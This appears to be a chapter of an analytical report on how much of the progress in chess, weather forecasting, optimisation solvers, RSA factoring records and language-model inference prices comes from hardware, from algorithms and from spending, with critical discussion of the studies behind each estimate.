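Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same relationship in five fields. In each, they collected records of performance and the computing power used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The chess records run from 1957 to 2019 and come from games against people until 2006, then from the computer world championship. The data for the board game Go start in 1990.

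The measure for weather was the accuracy of temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The measure for proteins was the score, from 0 to 100, that researchers receive in a regular contest to predict a molecule's three-dimensional shape. The measure for oil was the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil.

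The second-to-last column gives the share of the variation in performance across records that computing statistically accounts for, and the last column gives the same share for changes from one record to the next.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation | Share of variation in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
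| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73–94% | 0.4–37% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

In all five fields, steady gains accompanied exponential growth in computing power. Raising a chess program's rating by 100 Elo points took about 2.6 times as much computing power, and raising it by 500 points took more than 100 times as much. Cutting the error of a three-day temperature forecast by one degree took about 1,000 times as much. Thompson and colleagues conclude that progress will become expensive if the price of computing stops falling.

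In chess and Go, part of this finding comes from the rating scale, which is logarithmic. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. The same regression sounds less discouraging when expressed as odds, since ten times the computing multiplies them by about four. The weather result is more informative because degrees of temperature are not logarithmic.

Weather forecasting models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the width of the blocks takes about eight times as much computing. Between 1979 and 2016, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced the width of its blocks from 210 kilometres to 9. By the same rule, that change alone would have taken nearly 13,000 times as much computing. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the results vary, which can multiply the computing needed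 by another 50 to 100.

### What a correlation can't separate

The 88% for chess is the share of the variation in ratings that computing power accounts for, which can differ from the share of progress that came from hardware. Suppose that every decade computers become ten times as fast and programs ten times as efficient, and that each improvement adds 120 Elo points, so ratings rise by 240 points a decade. A regression of ratings on computing power alone would show a gain of 240 points per tenfold increase and account for 100% of the variation, although hardware contributed only half of the gain.

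Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that time series normally have this problem. Their main defence is that engineers have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. NOAA, for example, tests whether a computer twice as fast would be worth buying by letting a calculation run for two hours instead of the usual limit of one. They add that organisations are unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference.

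Both arguments show that computing helps, but not how much of the past improvement it caused. The paper is more careful in places, crediting computing together with the algorithms needed to use it. On that reading, the percentages include what Christiano calls adaptation.

The last column of the table compares changes, which is a stricter test because two quantities that merely rise together over decades will usually fail it. In chess, the effect of computing is no longer significant at the 5% level. In weather, it remains significant only for forecasts three days ahead. These results show that the high percentages depend largely on the shared upward trend. Computing may still have been important, since programmers may need years to make use of a new machine and single results are noisy, both of which could hide its effect in this test.

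In chess, the measure of computing also reflects improvements in software. Thompson and colleagues counted positions searched per second, and a better-written program searches more positions on the same machine. For example, Regan describes a way of storing the board as 64-bit numbers that lets a program update a rook's possible moves in two processor steps.

The experiments with fixed programs can be used to check the 242-point figure. For each tenfold increase in computing, Rebel gained about 120 points and Stockfish 3 about 210. Stockfish 8 gained about 750 at the low end of its computing range and about 80 at the high end. An average of 242 is therefore plausible over sixty years, since computers were slow for most of that time, but it overstates what faster hardware adds now.

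The protein data are the clearest evidence that the correlation can mislead. Thompson and colleagues checked about 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five systems, including two versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network. An appendix describes a test in which the developers of an older program, Rosetta, simply ran it for longer. On the hardest proteins, ten times the computing raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100 according to the regression results, or by 3% according to the accompanying text. Even the higher figure is well below the 6.7 points in the main analysis. Most of the 6.7-point gain probably came from better methods that happened to use more computing.

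The oil estimate is also fragile. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that should have added about 228 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100. Thompson and colleagues explain the gap by estimating that drilling became harder as companies used up the easy sites, which by itself would have lowered the success rate by 14 points a year. They had hoped to include three other companies, but two had too few data points and they did not trust the records of the third.

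### Forecasts from neural networks

More accurate weather forecasts no longer always require more computing. Conventional models calculate the physics of the atmosphere step by step. AI weather models instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and can then make a forecast with far less arithmetic. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. It was more accurate than the European Centre's main physical model on about 90% of 1,380 test measures.

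The European Centre began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025, and estimates that the model uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as a conventional one. In December 2025 NOAA introduced an AI model that makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing its main physical model uses. On the trend that Thompson and colleagues found, cutting computing by that much would add about 0.8 degrees Fahrenheit to the error of a three-day temperature forecast. NOAA instead reported better forecasts of large-scale weather patterns, but worse forecasts of hurricane strength.

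These savings apply only to producing each forecast. DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 chips, using 39 years of global weather data that the European Centre had reconstructed by combining observations with a physical model. Conventional systems also still prepare the estimate of current weather from which the AI models start each forecast.

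## Linear programming, satisfiability and factoring: progress from better algorithms

Linear programming, satisfiability and factoring problems have exact answers that anyone can check, unlike chess and weather forecasting, where programs give better or worse answers. Researchers can therefore compare an old program with a new one by timing them, and all three problems have long records of such comparisons.

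Linear programming finds the best quantities of several things within a set of limits. Oil refineries use it to decide how much of each crude oil to buy and blend. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Software installers use it to find versions of programs that work together. Factoring means splitting a number into primes. RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, is secure only while nobody can factor the large number in the key.

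### One production plan

The best-known figure for algorithmic progress comes from Martin Grötschel. It appeared in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by a council of science advisers to the US president, and Kurzweil cited it in his reply to Allen and Greaves. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear programming methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

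The figure of 82 years is extrapolated from runs of several versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a PC of the early 2000s. The 1988 version took 29.8 days and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a measured speedup of about 43,600 times from better algorithms. Multiplying the 29.8 days by 1,000, a round estimate of how much slower the machines of 1988 were, gives 82 years.

The model had about 1.6 million variables, probably too many for an ordinary computer of 1988 to store. A planner at the time would have built a smaller model, and the later software would probably have gained much less on it. Grötschel's example uses a task from the later date, just as a Paasche index uses quantities from the later period.

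Broader studies found smaller gains for linear programming. Robert Bixby, who developed CPLEX, estimated that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms became about 3,300 times as fast and machines about 1,600 times as fast. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Thorsten Koch and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new solvers on many problems. The last column of the table compares the two gains on a logarithmic scale, where 100% means that algorithms and hardware contributed equally.

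| Source | Problems | Period | Hardware | Algorithms | Algorithms relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel | One linear program | 1988–2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 154% |
| Bixby | Many linear programs | 1988–2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | 110% |
| Koch and colleagues | Many linear programs | 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 73% |
| Koch and colleagues | Many mixed-integer programs | 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 131% |

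Grötschel's algorithmic factor is 13 times Bixby's for almost the same period, so his one production plan does not represent the field well. His conclusion that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware holds up better and fails only for linear programming after 2001.

Koch and colleagues also warn that their averages understate algorithmic progress. The old solvers could not solve many problems that now take seconds, so these problems have no old solving time from which to calculate a speedup.

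### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked for the same kind of evidence across computer science. Grace used three kinds of data to separate the effects of better algorithms and faster hardware. Some tests ran different programs on the same machines. For chess and Go, Grace estimated the gain from faster hardware and subtracted it from the total. For physics simulations, Grace used breakdowns published by researchers in the field.

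| Domain | Progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5–15% a year | Little, since machines barely changed |
| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, since the hardware was the same |
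| Machine learning | Shrinking yearly gains in percentage accuracy | No overall estimate |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In chess, for example, hardware accounts for half of all progress, so the figure is 100%. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the range "with low confidence".

The satisfiability data are the most detailed. Competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 timed many solvers on thousands of problems. For the 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best solving time fell by an average of 35% over two years, or 19% a year. For randomly generated problems, Grace found a yearly fall of 12% for the easier ones and 29% for the harder ones. These figures are mostly higher than the 5–15% in the summary of Grace's report.

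An average like this depends on how one weights the problems. Solving times ranged over six orders of magnitude, so the slowest few problems would dominate a comparison of total times. Grace instead gave every problem equal weight. Performance improved by 9% a year on problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

The choice of problems matters even more. João Marques-Silva, a satisfiability researcher, had collected problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times, though the hardware he used is unclear. Another was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 2001. Grace trusts competitions more than retrospective collections like his, because organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how the solvers will do. Even competitions may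 overstate a field's progress, since developers work hardest on what people measure.

The choice of scale can also affect whether progress seems to be slowing. Raising a translation program's accuracy from 30% to 35% removes a fourteenth of its errors, while raising it from 90% to 95%, also a gain of five percentage points, removes half of them. Grace argues that the second gain probably adds more to the program's usefulness, so the shrinking yearly gains in machine learning need not mean that progress was slowing in any way that mattered.

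In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would rapidly improve their own software. Grace wanted to know how fast this might happen, and suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an explosion might take about as long. But Grace also expected advanced AI to do research faster than people and to attract more investment, so past rates of progress are weak evidence of how fast an explosion would be.

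### Why the gain depends on the size of the problem

A simple way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. A better method repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones and takes about n log₂ n steps. Dividing one by the other gives a speedup of n / log₂ n:

| Items in the list | Steps, old method | Steps, new method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
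| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 33 million |

All three speedups come from the same invention. If each step of the new method took 20 times as long as a step of the old one, the new method would be only five times as fast for 1,000 items, and slower for 100.

The better algorithm also increases the benefit of a faster computer. With the old method, as with Lanier's file indexing, a computer 100 times as fast can handle only ten times as many items. With the new one, it can handle about 84 times as many, starting from a list that takes a trillion steps. The gains from hardware and algorithms multiply here, so how much credit each gets depends on the size of the list.

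*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the methods for solving one problem. It counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if the worst-case number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. The families averaged only 1.44 improvements each after their first algorithm.

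About half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For moderate-sized problems, between 30% and 43% of families had improved at least as fast as hardware, but the typical family had lagged behind. For problems with billions or trillions of data points, algorithms became a larger source of progress than hardware.

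Grace found fairly smooth progress, whereas Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps, mostly because they measured different things. Grace mainly timed programs that people used, which get faster through many small changes. Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in how a program's work grows with the size of the problem, so their measure leaves out much of what made commercial solvers faster.

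An improvement in the worst case can also be useless in practice. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even the best algorithm for 3-SAT, where each condition involves at most three variables, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by a Claude model, that takes 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n.

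This is an important result about how hard the problem is, but it doesn't determine the running time for any particular n. Suppose, for illustration, that the old exponent is 0.4n and the new one is 1,000n / log₂ n. The new algorithm is faster only when n exceeds 2²⁵⁰⁰, which is far more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Factoring records

The largest number anyone has factored is a measure of capability. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored a 129-digit number, RSA-129, in 1994. They had much faster computers than existed in 1977, but also a better method, the quadratic sieve.

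The basic idea is to write a number as a difference of two squares. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a large number N, a few pairs of squares whose difference is a multiple of N are usually enough. Sieving searches for smaller relations, and linear algebra then finds which of them to combine to build such squares.

The number field sieve, a more complicated version of this idea, soon replaced the quadratic sieve. *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) reports that a 130-digit number took only a fraction of the computer time spent on RSA-129. The number field sieve has been the standard method for records ever since. The work it requires grows roughly as

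exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

At the size of recent records, ten more digits multiply the work by about 2.6.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much hardware contributed. The record rose from 120 digits in 1993 to 232 in 2009, where it still stood when Grace wrote. Factoring the larger number takes about 700,000 times as much work, according to the formula. Grace estimates that computing power grew 10,000-fold over two decades, which leaves a factor of about 70 for better programs and the use of more computers. We can't tell from the records alone how much each of those two contributed, because nobody held the budget fixed.

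In 2020 a team factored the 250-digit number RSA-250 with CADO-NFS, a free program for the number field sieve. The computation took 2,700 core-years, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to the announcement reproduced in *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). The record stood for more than six years, until two larger numbers were factored within 16 days in September 2026.

| Number | Digits | Computing | Method | AI help |
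|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 (2020) | 250 | 2,700 core-years | Number field sieve on ordinary processors | None reported |
| RSA-260 (2026) | 260 | 13.4 GPU-years | Number field sieve on graphics chips | Devin agents |
| RSA-896 (2026) | 270 | About 30 GPU-years | Number field sieve on graphics chips | Claude |

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and optimise the code for graphics chips (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the runs, according to Lu's technical account, which kjfriedo summarised in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. An early Scientific American article, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, had incorrectly suggested that he did not use AI.

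Lu used a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS rather than a new factoring algorithm. Sieving took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 GPU-days and produced 13.85 billion relations. The linear algebra used a matrix with about 656 million rows. Lu valued the computing at about $414,000 and estimated that sieving cost about a tenth as much as with the best previously public methods. This estimated saving reflects both better code and a different kind of chip.

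Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored RSA-896 "with Claude" on 19 September. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs and that the job took ten days. Factoring RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as much GPU time as factoring RSA-260, close to the formula's prediction of 2.6, though the two jobs may have used different chips.

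The jump after six years without a new record therefore doesn't mean that factoring suddenly became more powerful. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing and was "certainly feasible". The record depends on who tries to break it, so it is only a lower limit on the size of number that could be factored. AI agents may have changed who tries, mainly by reducing the expert labour an attempt requires.

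The cost of factoring a fixed number has fallen more steadily. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* program, which uses the older quadratic sieve, factors the 100-digit RSA-100 in 51 seconds on one Nvidia H100. Lu's estimate implies a price of about $3.50 per GPU-hour, so this costs about five cents. RSA-155, a record when it was factored in 1999, took the program about 700 GPU-hours, or about $2,500.

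In October 2026, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) used ideas from the 3-SAT result to lower the proven upper limit on the number of steps needed to factor N without random choices. The old limit was about N^(1/5), and the new one grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. This is an enormous improvement by Sherry and Thompson's measure. But it did not reduce the computation needed for record factorizations, because the number field sieve already appears to run that fast in practice, although nobody has proved that it always does.

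Most websites use 2,048-bit keys. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a number of that size with the number field sieve would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. By the same formula, older 1,024-bit keys need about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or some 900 GPU-years, which would cost roughly $28 million at Lu's price. In November, AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

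## The price of a fixed test score for language models

Old factoring records have become cheap to repeat. Economists and AI researchers have also estimated what it costs today to match a recent best result from language models, the programs behind chatbots. Language models are judged by their test scores, whereas a factorization is simply right or wrong. Estimates of how fast the price of a given quality falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

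### Paying by the token

Companies sell access to language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Customers pay one price for the tokens they send in and a higher one for the tokens the model writes. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. Price comparisons often blend the two in a ratio of three to one, which for GPT-4 gives (3 × 30 + 60) / 4 = $37.50. The cost of an answer also depends on its length:

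cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Since late 2024 many models have been reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, for half a cent. If its successor costs $5 per million but uses 10,000 tokens, the answer costs five cents, ten times as much, even though the price per token has halved.

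Price per token can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were nearly three times as expensive, but the cost of reaching that score still fell to about a third in eight months.

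### The price-performance frontier

Suppose model A scores 60% on a test for $1, model B scores 80% for $10, and model C scores 55% for $2. Anyone who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose C, because A scores higher and costs less. A and B make up the price-performance frontier, the set of models whose scores no other model matches or beats without costing more.

On this frontier, the fixed-task cost is the price of the cheapest model that scores at least 60%, fixed-budget performance is the best score available for $1, and frontier capability is the highest score at any price.

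*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast each of these changed on three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The AIME test consists of practice problems for an American high-school mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software. The scores and token counts come from Epoch AI, and the prices come from old copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each model, the paper uses the lowest price any provider charged. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, when the first version of the paper came out.

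They then fitted this equation to the models on the frontier:

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost changes at a constant score. For GPQA Diamond, the result is equivalent to a β₂ of −1.67 in natural logarithms, so the cost fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

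| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fivefold to tenfold annual fall. The evidence for software is weak, because it rests on 13 observations and its interval starts below 1, which is consistent with no fall. The other two intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the regression treats all observations as independent, even when several come from one model whose price changed.

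The price of a fixed score falls more slowly across all models than on the frontier. The researchers suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. Selection also contributes, since a new model joins the frontier only if it improves on earlier ones in price or score. The frontier is still the right sample for a customer who can switch to the cheapest adequate model. Customers who can't switch do worse, and the study excludes price increases, which mostly happened when cheap providers stopped offering old models.

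### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, because software needs less computation for the same result, or because sellers accept smaller profits. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. On the frontier of open-weight models, the price of a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME.

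The researchers then assumed that hardware costs fell by 30% a year and multiplied both figures by 0.7, which leaves 3.2 and 3.3. They attribute this remaining threefold yearly fall to algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token).

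The hardware figure comes from an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. As with the mainframe prices from 1951 to 1983, this is equivalent to a smaller fall in price, about 23% rather than 30%. Dividing by 1.3 would give an algorithmic factor of 3.5 or 3.6, and using Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49% a year for AI chips would give 3.1. The mistake, if it is one, therefore makes little difference. The statistical uncertainty is much larger, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond.

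Two other results make the threefold figure less certain. Across all open-weight models, not only those on the frontier, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2-fold a year before adjusting for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their estimate with an experiment by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found that better models made AI 3.1 times as energy-efficient from 2023 to 2025, a gain of only about 1.8-fold a year.

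The effect of competition seems to vary by subject. The price of a fixed score fell about 1.2 times as fast for all frontier models as for open-weight ones on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as fast on AIME. The researchers also found a sudden drop in the price of GPQA scores between 40% and 60%, with no matching drop among open-weight models. They suspect this happened because sellers cut their margins.

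### New results get cheaper fastest

The average also combines very different rates of price decline. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on GPQA Diamond and found that the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

Models reached the highest scores most recently, and later work suggests that how recently a score was reached may determine how fast its cost falls. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises *The plunging price of thought*, a longer Epoch AI study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. Emberson and Roodman find that the cost of a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

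One possible explanation, from Roodman and Bye, is that the first company to reach a level of performance can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price is a fall in profit margins and is weak evidence of technical progress. Another possibility is that developers of a new system concentrate on getting it to work and leave many easy savings for later.

One of their examples shows how fast the price can fall early on. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold reduction. That is roughly 80-fold a year, about six times the average rate, so this rate would be a poor guide to the price of an older result.

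In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the fall in prices. A subsidy would lower prices, but it would make them fall faster only if it had been growing relative to the cost of each answer. Outsiders can't easily check this because most of the companies don't publish what each model costs to run.

### The best model gets more expensive

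Matching an old score became cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Newer record-holders were larger or wrote out much more reasoning. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

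The two trends are compatible. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. How fast the cost of a record is rising is uncertain because the study identifies only five to seven record-holders on each test.

Testing has become more expensive as a result. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars, which university groups may not be able to afford. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI argued that these two trends make it harder to evaluate and prepare for abilities that AI is about to gain. An ability may first appear at a price that few testers can pay and become cheap soon afterwards.

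The philosopher Toby Ord sees a more lasting problem in the cost of running models. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but each long task a model works on adds a new cost. Epoch AI replied that such costs don't stay high for long. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, and costs fall tenfold a year, the job will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

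That reply assumes that models with the same score can do the same work. Epoch AI itself adds that distilled models tend to be more brittle and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model may therefore match an older, larger one on GPQA Diamond but fail at work the older model could do. Strong general abilities may also require a minimum model size, however well developers train the model.

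### How much of the progress came from spending more

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running the test had stayed the same. They first used a regression to measure the yearly rise in the logit of the score, then repeated it with the cost of the test as a second explanatory variable.

For the 53 frontier observations on GPQA Diamond, the yearly rise was 1.30 without controlling for cost and 0.68 with the control. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise in a year to 79% and 66% respectively. The claim that about half of the progress on this test was associated with higher spending is based on this difference. Controlling for cost reduced the yearly rise much less on the other tests, from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified.

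The record-holders don't show the same pattern. The scores of the seven on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.00 a year with or without the control for cost. On AIME, the control raised the trend of the five record-holders from 2.5 to 3.3, which would mean that more expensive models did worse than cheaper ones of the same date. This is hard to believe, and suggests that the effects of date and cost can't be separated using a handful of models whose costs and scores rose together. The record-holders therefore neither support nor refute the claim about spending.

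Even in the larger sample, the result is a correlation. Developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models that do better when they work longer on a problem. An older model without this training would have gained much less from the same spending. As with chess programs written for faster computers, some of the improvement needed both the new method and the extra computation, and a regression can't divide that part between them.

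The regression is more useful to a customer with a fixed budget. On GPQA Diamond, the scores this customer could get rose about half as fast as the frontier. The customer did much better on AIME, where at one point models that cost $0.10 to test matched the scores that models costing $1.00 had achieved three months earlier.

### Where 900-fold came from

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had reported much faster falls in March 2025, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They took the score of a well-known model, such as GPT-4, and looked for successively cheaper models that scored at least as well. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and on which model's score they used.

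They estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. Comparing only these two prices gives a fall of about 27-fold a year. Their estimate is higher because it comes from a trend line that starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

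The 900-fold yearly rate is much less reliable. It appears to be the rate for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which is based on four models released within seven months. Over that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60-fold. The yearly rate assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same speed for another five months.

Gundlach and colleagues say their estimates are lower because they counted the tokens each model used, studied a later period, and had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark. Counting tokens probably explains the least. In a note quoted on the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI reported checking six of its trends against the cost of running the whole test. The largest difference was between 400-fold and 200-fold a year, and both rates are far above tenfold.

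The choice of scores probably explains more. Cottier's team started each trend with the release of a notable model, often when its score was new, and the price of a score falls fastest soon after it is first reached. Epoch AI later described these estimates as weak evidence on reasoning models and unusually vulnerable to contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. A contaminated small model can appear to match an older model's ability at a very low price.

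In 2025, Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed a different measure, the cost-of-pass, defined as the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost-of-pass is four cents. Researchers can use it to compare cheap, unreliable models with expensive, reliable ones, though it leaves out the cost of checking which answers are correct. According to Gundlach and colleagues, who applied the same method to two mathematics tests, the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME.

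### Price indexes for the whole market

All these studies track the lowest price of reaching a given score. But national statisticians need an average over everything on sale, and two recent papers calculate one with hedonic regression, the method already used for computers.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data for February 2024 to October 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They related each model's price per token to its capability, its speed, the length of text it can handle, whether it is a reasoning model and whether it is open-weight, giving more weight to models that sold more tokens. At constant quality, prices fell by 71% a year, or 3.4-fold.

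Sellers did not achieve this by cutting the prices of existing models. A matched-model index, which follows the same versions from week to week, fell by 14% a year when every version counted equally. It rose by about 11% a year when versions were weighted by sales, because the sellers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised low introductory prices. List prices changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations.

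Quality-adjusted prices fell because new models offered more for the money and customers switched to them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of the marketplace's revenue in early 2025. Its price never changed, but it lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

The average price that customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. If prices at constant quality fell to 29% of their earlier level each year and the average price paid fell to 83%, the average token each year came from a model worth 2.9 times as much, at constant prices, as the year before (0.83 / 0.29). On a logarithmic scale, buyers took about 85% of the gain as better models and 15% as lower prices. Weekly sales on OpenRouter also rose, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

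The marketplace is not typical of the whole industry, because its customers are mostly developers who can switch models by changing one line of code, and it excludes large companies with negotiated discounts. Zhang and colleagues also measured price per token, so their index doesn't account for newer models generating more tokens.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculated a much slower fall in price, about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The index uses list prices from 86 providers and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. The matched-model version of the index fell by about 7% a year. As in the OpenRouter data, almost all of the decline came from new models, and half of it occurred in February and September 2025.

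Zhu also tested how far the result depends on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that tie the scale together showed signs of possible contamination. Removing them barely changed the models' ranking (correlation 0.998), but under two of the three statistical methods it reduced the yearly fall in log price by 0.40 to 0.51, which is about as large as the main estimate of 0.51. A price index depends on the size of the gaps between models, which benchmarks measure much less reliably than the ranking.

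Prices also fall slowly when models are compared by market tier rather than by quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into tiers and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These rates don't account for improvements in quality, even though an economy model of 2026 is far better than one of 2023.

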